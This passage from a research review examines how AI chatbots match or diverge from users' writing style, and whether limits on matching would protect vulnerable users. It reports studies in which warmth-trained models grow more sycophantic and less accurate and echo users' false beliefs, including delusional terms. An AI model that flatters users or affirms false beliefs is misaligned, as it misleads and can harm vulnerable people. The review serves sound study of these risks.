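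The two results are compatible because LSM measures how similar two people's writing is, while the coordination score measures how much one reacts to the other. Suppose personal pronouns make up 14% of a user's words and usually 5% of an assistant's. If the assistant raises its rate to 7% for this user, it has adapted a good deal, but the LSM is only 0.67. A person whose usual rate is 12%, and who doesn't adapt, scores 0.92. An assistant with a strong style can therefore adapt to every user and still write less like them than a person who doesn't adapt.

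The scores for single classes of words show the same thing. In Durandard and colleagues' LSM results, models generally matched people best on prepositions and worst on negations. In Blevins's English results, ChatGPT's coordination score was highest for negations and lowest for prepositions. Everybody uses prepositions at a similar rate, so their LSM is high even without adaptation. Negations are rarer, so small differences in how often two people use them lower the LSM a lot. The coordination score for prepositions has almost no room to rise, because nearly every long reply contains one whatever the user wrote.

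The usual human range is also a poor standard for these logs, because two people chatting are doing much the same thing, whereas a user might type a two-line instruction and get an essay. Durandard and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend on the setting. When they had models continue 571 passages from novels, a more even comparison, the scores rose to around 0.80, within the 0.75 to 0.88 that the software's developers consider normal for texts other than conversations.

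Durandard and colleagues wanted models to match a user's style more closely, and tried three ways to make Llama 3 do it. Explaining the LSM formula and asking for the highest possible score raised the average score by 7%. Giving the model the persona of an empathetic, supportive assistant raised it by 6%, and adjusting word probabilities as the model wrote raised it by 13%. The model evidently wasn't matching function words as closely as it could, and telling it to match them more closely had only a modest effect.

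*Shared Meaning, Separate Styles* found that style diverged in about 57% of its conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong, but it still describes the accommodation as led by the AI. This agrees with Blevins's finding that ChatGPT adapts more than its users do. In Blevins's Chinese sample, ChatGPT scored 0.050 on function words, while users scored 0.016. ChatGPT's noun score of 0.590 was the highest of any language.

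An assistant can reuse a user's nouns in every reply while its style grows less like theirs. For example, the user's messages might get shorter as the conversation goes on while the assistant keeps writing full paragraphs. If styles drifted at random, we would expect about half of the conversations to end up further apart, so the 57% is less striking than it may seem.

### Models in a person's place

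These logs don't include what a person would have written in the assistant's place. The best evidence on that comes from the substitution experiment by Blevins and colleagues, which compared each model reply with the human reply it replaced. They tested eight open models from the Llama and Gemma families, each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version, on three collections of dialogue, for a total of 48 combinations of model version and collection.

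The models repeated words from the previous turn significantly more than the human reply did in 79% of the combinations, and matched that turn's length more closely in 63%. They repeated proper nouns significantly more in only 35%, and the nine classes of function words in 10% to 56%, depending on the class. Models therefore often converge more than people in the same position, but for most classes of function words they usually don't.

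Tuning generally reduced convergence. Instruction-tuned models added more new words than pretrained ones and were often closer to the human replies. In the everyday dialogues, the tuned models sometimes matched function words less than the people they replaced did, particularly in the Gemma family. Larger models tended to converge slightly less, though the difference was not significant.

Names were the exception. Pretrained models repeated names from the previous turn about as often as people did, while instruction-tuned models repeated them significantly more. Repetition was also much higher for names in the latest turn than for names mentioned earlier. But in radio interviews, models often repeated fewer names and fewer words than people did, so even this pattern depends on the kind of conversation.

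This exception matters when repeating a user's words would concede a false belief. "The Watchers" is a proper noun, and instruction-tuned models seem unusually likely to repeat proper nouns. The dialogues mostly contained ordinary names, and nobody in them was deluded, so the finding doesn't show that an assistant would accept the Watchers as real. But a limit that covered only slang, spelling and tone wouldn't prevent this kind of repetition.

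### Grammar, and how much of it a reply contains

Eberstadt reanalysed the everyday dialogues from this experiment and got a seemingly contradictory result. All eight instruction-tuned models shared more grammar with the previous turn than the human replies or their own pretrained versions did. They reused about 19% to 26% of the grammar rules in that turn, compared with 14% to 17% for the pretrained models.

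Tuning can increase one kind of matching while reducing another, as in an example from Blevins and colleagues. Someone in a shop says, "Yes, our over-the-counter medicine is over there on that shelf." The pretrained Gemma model answers "Thank you." The instruction-tuned one answers "Great. And how much is a bottle of 200?" The second reply shares more grammar with the message because "a bottle" has the same structure as "that shelf". But it matches less well on conjunctions because it contains "and", while the message has none. "Thank you" also has none, so it counts as a perfect match on that class of words.

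Neither reply imitates the message much. The tuned model wrote more, so it had more chances to use a rule that was also in the message. Eberstadt therefore compared replies again, holding constant the number of different grammar rules they contained. The table gives the odds that a model reused a rule, relative to the odds for the human reply. Each row shows the range across eight models.

| | Replies as written | Replies with the same amount of grammatical structure |
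|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models | 0.97 to 1.27 times | 1.98 to 2.51 times |
| Instruction-tuned models | 1.49 to 2.22 times | 0.92 to 1.69 times |

Correcting for reply size reverses the order. Pretrained models write short replies, but for replies of the same size, their odds of reusing the message's grammar were about twice those of people. Instruction-tuned models write fuller replies, and their odds were 0.604 times those of pretrained models at the same reply size. This agrees with Blevins and colleagues, who found that tuning mostly reduces convergence.

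After accounting for reply size, five of the eight tuned models in Eberstadt's paper still reused significantly more than humans did, by 18% to 69%. The odds for the other three, all Gemma models, were not detectably different from those of people. The paper's full title says that tuned models don't reuse more than humans do after this adjustment, but that holds for only those three.

Much of the tuned models' extra overlap has little to do with the person they are answering. Eberstadt also compared each reply with a random message from another conversation, and the odds of sharing a rule with that message were about twice as high for tuned models as for pretrained ones. Both kinds of model overlapped more with the message they were answering than with the random one, but the increase was smaller for tuned models. A model that writes in complete, conventional sentences will resemble anyone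 else who writes that way.

All 16 models' replies were closer to the message than the human reply was, in both wording and overall meaning. Tuning increased similarity of meaning in all eight pairs of models, but similarity of wording in only four. People sometimes change the subject, and Eberstadt didn't check these two measures against unrelated messages, so the results may only show that models stick more closely to the topic.

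The set-up also differs from normal use of an assistant. Blevins and colleagues told the models to continue the conversation, so even the tuned ones were writing as a customer or a film character instead of as an assistant. They also cut each reply off after 40 tokens, roughly 30 words. An assistant answering a question about medicines would usually write much more, and the extra length alone would make its grammar overlap more with the user's.

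### A style that comes from tuning

Instruction tuning seems to give models a more recognisable style of their own, which would explain why they match function words less. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025) found that models differed from human writers in grammar and rhetoric, and differed more after instruction tuning. Conjunctions are one example. The largest tuned Gemma model used more of them than the person it replaced in 47% of its replies, and more than its pretrained version in 59%.

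A model can keep a style like this even after reading the user's writing. In the experiment in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants gave a model a few bullet points, from which it drafted a text such as an apology letter. If the model had picked up each person's style from their notes, two drafts for the same person should have been more alike than drafts for different people. The researchers detected no such difference (p = .697). However, bullet points contain little style to copy, and the model was writing on the participants' behalf instead of replying to them.

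These studies suggest that tuned assistants already follow something a little like the house style that some critics of matching want. They keep much of their own grammar and rhythm but pick up the user's subject matter and names for things. If a user asks about ibuprofen and "blood pressure pills" in lower-case slang, the assistant is more likely to repeat that phrase than the user's "ur". But none of the studies measured texting spellings, emphasis or emotional pitch, the features that users notice most and that a limit would probably target.

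### Whether human feedback rewards matching

RLHF is at most one part of instruction tuning. None of the convergence studies described so far separates it from the rest, so they can't show what effect it has.

Training could plausibly increase or reduce convergence. Eberstadt points out that people tend to like those who seem similar to them, so raters might prefer answers that resemble their own writing. Blevins and colleagues suggest that tuning encourages models to add new information, which would reduce repetition. Raters might also simply like polished prose. The finished model could reflect any of these preferences, and they could affect different features of its writing.

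One way to find out is to test reward models, which stand in for human raters during RLHF. If a reward model gives higher scores to answers in the user's style, RLHF should push the assistant towards matching. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) ran this test for African American English (AAE), which they call African American Language. They used rules to translate 1,843 requests and their answers into AAE, then had 17 reward models score combinations of the original and translated text.

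All 17 reward models gave higher scores to answers in Standard English than to answers in African American English (AAE), even when the request was in AAE. The effect sizes were moderate to large (0.34 to 0.85). Training an assistant with these reward models would therefore teach it not to match this dialect.

The results also hint that reward models slightly favor answers that match the request. The average preference for a Standard English answer was 0.62 when the request was in Standard English and 0.57 when it was in AAE, and the preference was weaker for AAE requests in 13 of the 17 models. We would expect this if matching the request raised an answer's score a little and Standard English raised it much more. But the difference is small, and the spread of scores can affect these effect sizes, so it may not reflect a real effect of matching.

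The translations are a weakness, because some reward models may have given lower scores to text that was simply strange. One answer had "upload" turned into "uploat", and AAE speakers had rated the method that produces such spellings only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs of texts for which people had written both versions. On those pairs, nine of the 17 models favoured AAE and six favoured Standard English. But the texts weren't answers to anything, so they can't show whether reward models favour answers that match the user's way of writing.

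Kou and colleagues came closest to comparing stages of training. They found that preference training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singlish. Together with the reward-model results, this suggests that human feedback may reward matching a user's variety of English when it has prestige and discourage it otherwise. Neither study covers casual style, sentence length or vocabulary, and a model could learn to drop AAE grammar while still copying a user's favourite words.

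*HumT DumT* (2025) measured how human-like the answers in preference datasets sounded, and found that people preferred slightly less human-like answers in every topic except greetings, presumably because an impersonal greeting sounds odd. This makes it less likely that raters reward chattiness in general. They could still reward answers that match the user's style, since a chatty user might want a chatty answer even if most other people don't.

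Raters may also not notice a match. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), three annotators used a sample of a writer's work to compare text that a model had adapted to that writer's style with text it hadn't adapted. They had difficulty telling the two apart, often choosing "Both", and made a clear choice in at most 91 of 396 cases. If people struggle to see a match when they are looking for one, they can't often reward it deliberately. They could still reward it without noticing, just as people converge without noticing.

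A better test would apply Mire and colleagues' method to ordinary differences in style. Suppose two users ask whether they can take ibuprofen, one tersely and the other at length. A researcher would write a terse answer and a long one with the same facts, then have a reward model score both answers for each user. If the terse answer scores higher for the terse user and the long answer scores higher for the other, the reward model favours matching. If the long answer scores higher for both users, the model favours long answers.

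The researcher could then test whether this preference for matching makes the assistant match more. They would save a copy of the model after pretraining, after training on example answers and after training on preferences, then give each copy the same requests in several styles. A jump in matching after the last stage would suggest that human feedback is a cause. The researcher would still need to repeat that stage without the reward for matching, because preference training also changes length and formality, which could explain the jump.

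### Long conversations and saved memory

Most of the evidence from real chats suggests that models don't match a user's writing more closely as a conversation goes on, even though they have more of it to imitate. *Who Accommodates Whom?* examined 1,319 WildChat conversations with GPT-4o and found that the model's adaptation levelled off after its first reply. Durandard and colleagues found that language style matching (LSM) fell slightly between the first exchange and the second, then stayed about the same.

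Users gradually moved towards GPT-4o in their use of pronouns, but not in words related to the topic. *Who Accommodates Whom?* also analysed 500 telephone calls between people, in which the speakers' language became slightly less alike during the call, if it changed at all. One test of this decline in similarity was significant (p = .022) and another fell just short of significance (p = .055). The users' gradual shift towards the model may therefore be more unusual than the model's own behaviour.

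*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* tested 32 trends, covering function words and nouns for both sides of the conversation in eight languages. Only ten were significant, some upward and some downward. The largest was in Chinese, where ChatGPT's noun score fell by about 0.05 with each exchange. This may be because users bring up new subjects as a conversation continues or because ChatGPT varies its vocabulary more, but the scores can't be used to tell which.

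Chang and Wang, in *Convergence, Reciprocity, and Asymmetry* (2025), reached a more positive conclusion using conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and models including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They measured how LSM changed over a conversation in more than 100 categories of words. The change was significantly above average in 58 categories, which they call convergent, and significantly below average in 40, which they call divergent. But a category with a below-average change can still be converging, so the split doesn't show how many categories moved apart.

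Similarity grew most clearly when Kandra and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4o talk to each other. They suggest this happens because a model can draw on the exact wording of everything said so far, whereas people remember little of it word for word. If so, the effect should be stronger in models that can take in longer conversations, but they tested only one model.

They also describe GPT-4o's adaptation as similar in extent to that of people, but the comparison is imprecise. Being in the same conversation raised the odds of a shared grammar rule by 9% to 36% for GPT-4o, based on the published margin of error, and by 20% to 31% for people on the telephone. GPT-4o could therefore be adapting less than people or somewhat more. Both sides of the GPT-4o conversations were also adapting to each other, which would bring them together faster than if one were a user with settled habits.

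None of these studies tested saved memory. WildChat's users didn't have it because they reached OpenAI's models through the researchers' own site instead of the ChatGPT app. Memory could increase matching by giving the model information about how someone usually writes. But it may have little effect on style if the saved notes are in the assistant's words. For example, the note "takes medication for high blood pressure" keeps the fact but loses the user's phrase "bp pills". A note about style, such as "likes short, casual replies", could still change every future conversation.

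A developer could fairly easily test whether memory increases matching by giving an assistant the same new request with memory off, with memory from the user who wrote it, and with memory from somebody who writes differently. If replies resemble the user's style only with that user's own memory, memory increases matching. If anyone's memory makes the replies more casual, memory is changing the tone without matching the person. The developer would also need to keep the saved facts the same in both sets of memory, because an assistant that knows about a user's illness has good reasons to write to them differently.

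The models in these studies are now old. The newest ones the researchers name are the Gemma 3 models, which Google released in March 2025, and the ChatGPT logs mostly concern GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. None of the convergence scores is known to come from a model released in 2026. Newer assistants are trained differently and work with much longer contexts, and some companies let users choose a personality. These changes could raise or lower convergence, and an instruction in a system prompt could outweigh all of them. A cap based on ChatGPT's noun score of 0.442 would therefore be based on versions of ChatGPT that hardly anyone still uses.

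## Whether diverging on purpose would protect vulnerable users

The evidence on this question is indirect. McMahon's chatbot diverged from its users on purpose, but it was debating a small group of mostly students. Other experiments compare two fixed styles, such as friendly and curt, that don't adapt to the user. Some of these experiments excluded people with psychiatric or neurological conditions. The case for or against diverging therefore depends mainly on studies of warmth, human-like wording and psychotherapy.

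### What each limit would change for three users

Three people might write to the same assistant. A man with a growing delusion writes, "The Watchers moved my keys AGAIN." A lonely 14-year-old writes, "nobody at school talks to me lol ur the only one who gets it". A woman of 78 explains in careful, full sentences that a man from her church has offered her a bond with a guaranteed 12% return, and asks whether she should move her savings into it.

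A house style would give all three the same plain, polite prose. The assistant would no longer echo the man's urgency, and it would sound less like a friend to the teenager. The woman would notice no difference because she already writes much like the assistant. If people trust advice more when it sounds like them, she would still be exposed to that effect.

A limit on copying certain features would let the assistant match the teenager's short messages and simple words without copying "lol" and "ur". It would help the man only if it also covered loaded names, since an assistant can repeat "the Watchers" even in a calm tone. It would not help the woman, whose message contains no slang or strong emotion to copy.

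Deliberate divergence seems most promising for the man, if the assistant becomes calmer as he becomes more agitated. The teenager might find a formal reply like "I am sorry to hear that you are experiencing difficulties with your peers" dismissive. A strict rule would backfire for the woman, because she writes formally and the assistant would have to become chummy to diverge from her style. A company could let the assistant diverge only towards calm and formality, but then the rule wouldn't affect her.

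An assistant that matched users until it detected danger might eventually change its style for the man. It might also do so for the teenager, though many teenagers say they are lonely. The woman gives no sign of distress. The danger lies in the bond, so the assistant would have to recognise a suspicious offer, and warning her about it would help her far more than changing its tone.

### Warmth can make a model less accurate

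A plainer style might protect people even if it didn't change how carefully they check advice, because the advice itself might be better. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite them more warmly while keeping the meaning, and trained the models on the rewritten replies. They then asked the models questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

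| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Retraining alone doesn't explain the errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise rewrites of the same replies, their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models, except the smallest, did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the problem.

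These results matter most for users like the teenager, since the warm models lost the most accuracy when the user was sad. But they support a plain house style more than divergence. The warm models were warm with everybody, and nobody tested a model that adjusted its warmth to the user. The rewrites also combined casual language with empathy and validation, so we can't tell whether writing "ur" by itself would make a model less accurate.

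The link between warmth and error may also be avoidable. Telling models to be warmer in a system prompt had smaller and less consistent effects than training them to be warmer. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports that nine of the thirteen models tested were more sycophantic when playing more agreeable characters, but one of the other four showed a moderate trend in the opposite direction. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, though they don't know whether it would work. All five of their models date from 2024, and companies may now train for tone more carefully.

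In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) report that warmth training also makes models easier to talk into harmful answers, and they think the training examples may be at fault. Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, found that warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. Cheung and Yang's proposed examples pair a disagreeable user with a warm, calming assistant, which shows that an assistant can diverge from a user's tone without being cold.

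Human ratings may not help developers separate warmth from flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that people who rate an AI's replies as more empathetic also tend to rate them as more sycophantic. A company that trained its assistant to avoid replies rated as sycophantic could also make it less warm.

### Less human-like wording

For *I am here for you* (2025), Kim, Xie and Yang recruited 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15, a group similar to the lonely teenager. They showed them two transcripts about a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas. In the "relational" transcript, the chatbot wrote lines such as "I've got your back no matter what happens". In the "transparent" one, it was still kind but said that AI has no feelings and talked about what many students experience. The children rated each chatbot from 1 to 5.

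| | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likeability | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the children found both styles similarly helpful, because the difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant (p = .082). But that difference was larger than the difference in trust, which was significant. This may be because the two analyses adjusted for different background factors. The study is therefore weak evidence that a plainer style is just as useful.

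The study also doesn't show that the children would have been safer. They read someone else's conversation and rated their trust on a single question. Both chatbots gave sensible advice, so the children had no reason to trust either one less. The student's lines also differed, opening with "Today was awful" in one transcript and "Today wasn't good" in the other, so the two chatbots weren't responding to quite the same distress.

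Two-thirds of the children who expressed a preference chose the relational chatbot, and 14% chose the transparent one. Those who chose the relational chatbot had worse family relationships and more stress and anxiety than those who chose the transparent one, and Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the relational style appeals to vulnerable children. But the children who chose it were about as anxious as other children, scoring 51 on a scale where 50 is average for American children. The 35 or so who chose the transparent chatbot were less anxious than average, with a score of 45. A company that withheld the relational style from everyone who preferred it would be withholding it from most teenagers.

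Among adults, human-like wording doesn't reliably raise trust. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 2,400 people in six countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes, then decided how many of 100 points to entrust to it in an investment game. The most human-like version had a name, used emojis, showed warmth and adapted to the user's style. Participants entrusted almost exactly as many points to it as to the most machine-like version (d = 0.002), and the sample was large enough to rule out even a small difference. But they sent the human-like version more messages (d = 0.25).

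This counts against the idea that matching makes people hand over money, although adapting to the user was only one of many changes. The chats were about everyday subjects such as food, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues list financial guidance and older adults among cases that still need testing. The extra messages may matter more for a lonely teenager, who could come to depend on a chatbot without believing everything it writes.

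The human-like versions also raised how much Brazilian participants said they trusted AI, while one of them lowered it among Japanese participants. Each country had only about 100 people per version, so these differences are uncertain. In *CompanionSim* (2026), US participants liked chatbots that behaved like companions slightly less than those that didn't, and had less confidence in their reliability. Reminders that the chatbot was an AI also reduced that confidence.

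Toning down a very warm assistant might reduce people's trust in it only slightly. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) set a chatbot's warmth to minimal, medium or maximal. Going from minimal to medium raised trust by 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, and going from medium to maximal added only about 0.06. Competence had a much larger effect, with trust 2.3 points higher at its highest setting than at its lowest.

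Kadambi and colleagues also separated two kinds of empathy. Users trusted a chatbot more when it seemed to understand their feelings. When it seemed to share those feelings, they found it more human-like but did not trust it more. This suggests a narrow cap that might suit the teenager, where the assistant could write "That sounds lonely" but leave out "I hate that this happened to you". The participants were mostly students, and none had a psychiatric disorder, so the result may not hold for people who are unwell.

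### What therapists do

Therapists generally match the style of the vulnerable people they talk to. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (Chiang, Laban and Gunes, 2025) reviews a study by Borelli and colleagues in which closer style matching between therapist and client predicted a better relationship and less distress after treatment. *The role of interpersonal coordination dynamics in alliance rupture and repair processes*, a systematic review, includes a study of one patient whose style matching with the therapist began to fall just before their relationship broke down.

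None of this shows that matching causes recovery. Clients may talk more like their therapists because the therapy is working, and a relationship that is going wrong could make two people's styles drift apart. Therapists also have training, supervision and a duty to the client. They can disagree with a client while sounding like them, which chatbots have not done reliably.

Therapists sometimes diverge too. Chiang and colleagues describe work by Miner and colleagues in which therapists adapted their pronouns and emotional tone to their patients, but often slowed down when a patient sped up. This is the best human precedent for an assistant that grows calmer as the user grows more agitated. Because the therapists kept adapting in other ways, it supports diverging on one feature, not on everything.

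Closeness can also backfire in therapy. Miner and colleagues found that therapists said "we" more as treatment went on, apparently to build rapport. But in *A natural language processing approach reveals first-person pronoun usage and non-fluency*, patients whose therapists said "we" more rated the relationship lower (a correlation of −0.45), though 15 patients with personality disorders accounted for most of this correlation. A phrase that comforts one person may seem presumptuous to another, and a therapist can see the reaction and adjust.

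### The cost of sounding cold

*Mind the Style*, by Erik Derner and colleagues, gives the clearest measurement of what people lose when a chatbot is curt. Participants had to find an embassy on a map using directions from either a friendly or a direct chatbot, both of which described the same route. About 76% of those with the friendly chatbot chose the right building, compared with 62% of those with the direct one. The friendly chatbot's users were also more satisfied, by six points on a scale from 19 to 133.

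But the two chatbots differed in how much help they gave as well as in tone. Derner and colleagues told the friendly one to repeat the directions patiently if the user seemed confused, and the direct one to be "brief, curt, and to the point" and not to offer any clarification. Some of the gap in success probably came from the extra help. A third group, which got plain written instructions and no chatbot, did best. Those instructions included details that the chatbots gave only when asked, so the result doesn't prove that plain wording is better. It does suggest that people can do well without warmth if the information is complete.

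The 312 people who used a chatbot were native English speakers in the United States, and the researchers excluded anyone who reported neurodiversity, dyslexia or a vision impairment. In a separate analysis, the friendly style clearly helped women but not men. The difference between the sexes was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. Derner and colleagues warn against giving women a friendly chatbot and men a direct one on this basis, and recommend letting users choose.

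A cold reply might lead someone in distress to stop confiding. Chiang and colleagues cite a study in which people wrote longer messages to an empathetic agent than to a neutral one and reported a greater improvement in mood. In another study they cite, a chatbot that adjusted slightly to the user's emotions seemed more competent, trustworthy and supportive. *CompanionSim* reports that people liked and trusted chatbots less when the chatbots gave invalidating replies, though a reply can be plain without dismissing what someone feels.

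There is less evidence that people leave. Chiang and colleagues mention an analysis of more than 106,000 text-therapy sessions in which clients were more likely to drop out when sessions focused on case management, and more likely to stay when they focused on relationships and emotions. This finding concerns the subject of the conversation more than its style.

Disclosure can help or harm the user, depending on what follows. A teenager who admits to suicidal thoughts gives the assistant a chance to direct them to help. But the teenager also gives intimate information to a company, as Kadambi and colleagues point out, and may confide in the assistant instead of a parent. Limiting how closely the assistant matches the teenager's writing would make things worse if it made the assistant colder and drove the teenager to a companion app with fewer safeguards.

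### Working out who is vulnerable

Any limit that applies only to vulnerable users requires a way to identify them. Suppose a detector correctly flags 80% of the people who show signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If 0.07% of users show those signs in a week, the share that OpenAI reported, a million users include 700 such people. The detector finds 560 of them and misses 140. It also flags about 9,990 others, so only about one in 19 flagged people shows those signs.

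A real detector could easily do worse. The language model that Mehta and colleagues used to label chat logs raised false alarms and also missed about a fifth of the user messages that most human raters considered delusional. The raters agreed with each other only moderately. Mehta and colleagues state that the system isn't suitable for diagnosis, screening the public or automatic enforcement, and that it may be especially likely to mislabel religious, figurative and fictional statements. An exception for fiction wouldn't solve this, because some of the conversations apparently began as role-play and gradually became sincere.

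A person's history may be more informative than any single message. In *AI Psychosis*, simulated users based on people who had written delusion-related posts used more delusional language as a conversation went on, while the other users' delusional language stayed level or decreased. But an assistant could use that history only by storing and analysing months of private writing. Mehta and colleagues warn that similar methods could help someone profile and exploit vulnerable people.

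Wrongly guessing that a user is vulnerable can also do harm. A novelist might lose a lively collaborator, and a devout person might find that the assistant becomes guarded whenever they mention God. People could also stop raising subjects that make it distant. Letting parents decide for their child would avoid the guessing, but in the study by Kim and colleagues, only 29% of parents preferred the transparent chatbot for their child, while 53% preferred the relational one.

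Even if the assistant correctly guesses that a user is vulnerable, changing its style could distress them. Kadambi and colleagues cite surveys in which many Americans who had intimate relationships with AI systems described distress when the system's behaviour changed or when it became obvious that the system was artificial. Brandt and Wang suspected that smaller shifts in style made their companion chatbot seem incoherent. A man who already believes in the Watchers might conclude that they had taken control of the assistant. A gradual change would be less alarming, and an assistant with a steady style would not need to change.

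A new style also wouldn't undo what the assistant had already written. In the chat logs, a chatbot's own earlier messages did the most to sustain delusions. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether chatbots can recover after a harmful reply. For this man, the assistant would need to depart from what it had already told him, whether or not it matched his writing style.

### A trial that could test it

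An ethical experiment could compare matching, a steady style and deliberate divergence without involving anyone who has active delusions. It would need to include harmless errors that participants had a fair chance of catching.

1. Recruit adults over 70 and adults who score high on a loneliness questionnaire, along with an equal number of other adults.
2. Start with a few minutes of ordinary chat so that the assistant has some writing to match.
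3. Ask everyone to choose between invented savings accounts, with the assistant's help and the full terms one click away.
4. Write the assistant's answers in advance. Most are right, but a few contain planted errors, such as a claim that an account has no withdrawal fee when the terms list one of £50.
5. Randomly assign each person to an assistant that matches their style, keeps one plain style, or becomes calmer and more formal than they are. Have independent raters check that the facts and the friendliness are the same in all three.
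6. Count how many planted errors people accept, how much correct advice they reject and how often they open the terms. Also record how well they understood the accounts, how useful they found the assistant and whether they left early.
7. Correct every error before the participant leaves.

Suppose people accept a particular planted error 50% of the time with the matching assistant, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 40%. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

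n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The second bracket measures how much individual answers vary, and the denominator is the square of the difference. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 384, and a slightly more exact version gives 388. The trial would need about 390 people per group, or 1,170 in total.

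That is the minimum. Testing all three pairs of groups with a standard correction for multiple comparisons would take a little over 500 people per group. If the true drop were only from 50% to 45%, each group would need about 1,560. Showing that a ten-point benefit existed only among the vulnerable half of participants would take a similar number per group, because the researchers would be comparing two differences instead of two percentages.

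Showing that a limit does little harm could take more participants than showing that it helps. Suppose 80% of participants follow the assistant's correct advice, and the researchers want to rule out a drop of more than five percentage points. Even if the style makes no difference, they would need about 1,000 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling it out.

Drop-out could also distort the results. If the diverging assistant annoyed trusting people so much that they left, those who stayed would look more careful even if the style had changed nobody's behaviour. The researchers should therefore plant the first error early and report how many of the people assigned to each group chose a suitable account, counting those who dropped out as not having done so.

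If the steady and diverging assistants both reduced the errors people accepted by about the same amount, a company would have no reason to go beyond a house style. If the diverging assistant made people reject good advice as often as bad, it would have made them warier but no better at judging advice.

The trial couldn't show what would help the man who believes in the Watchers. Mehta and colleagues suggest replaying real delusional conversations to test chatbots. A developer could stop such a conversation at one point, have the assistant continue from there in each of the three styles, and ask clinicians which replies still endorsed the delusion. This would show whether changing style affects what the assistant claims, but not how the man would react.
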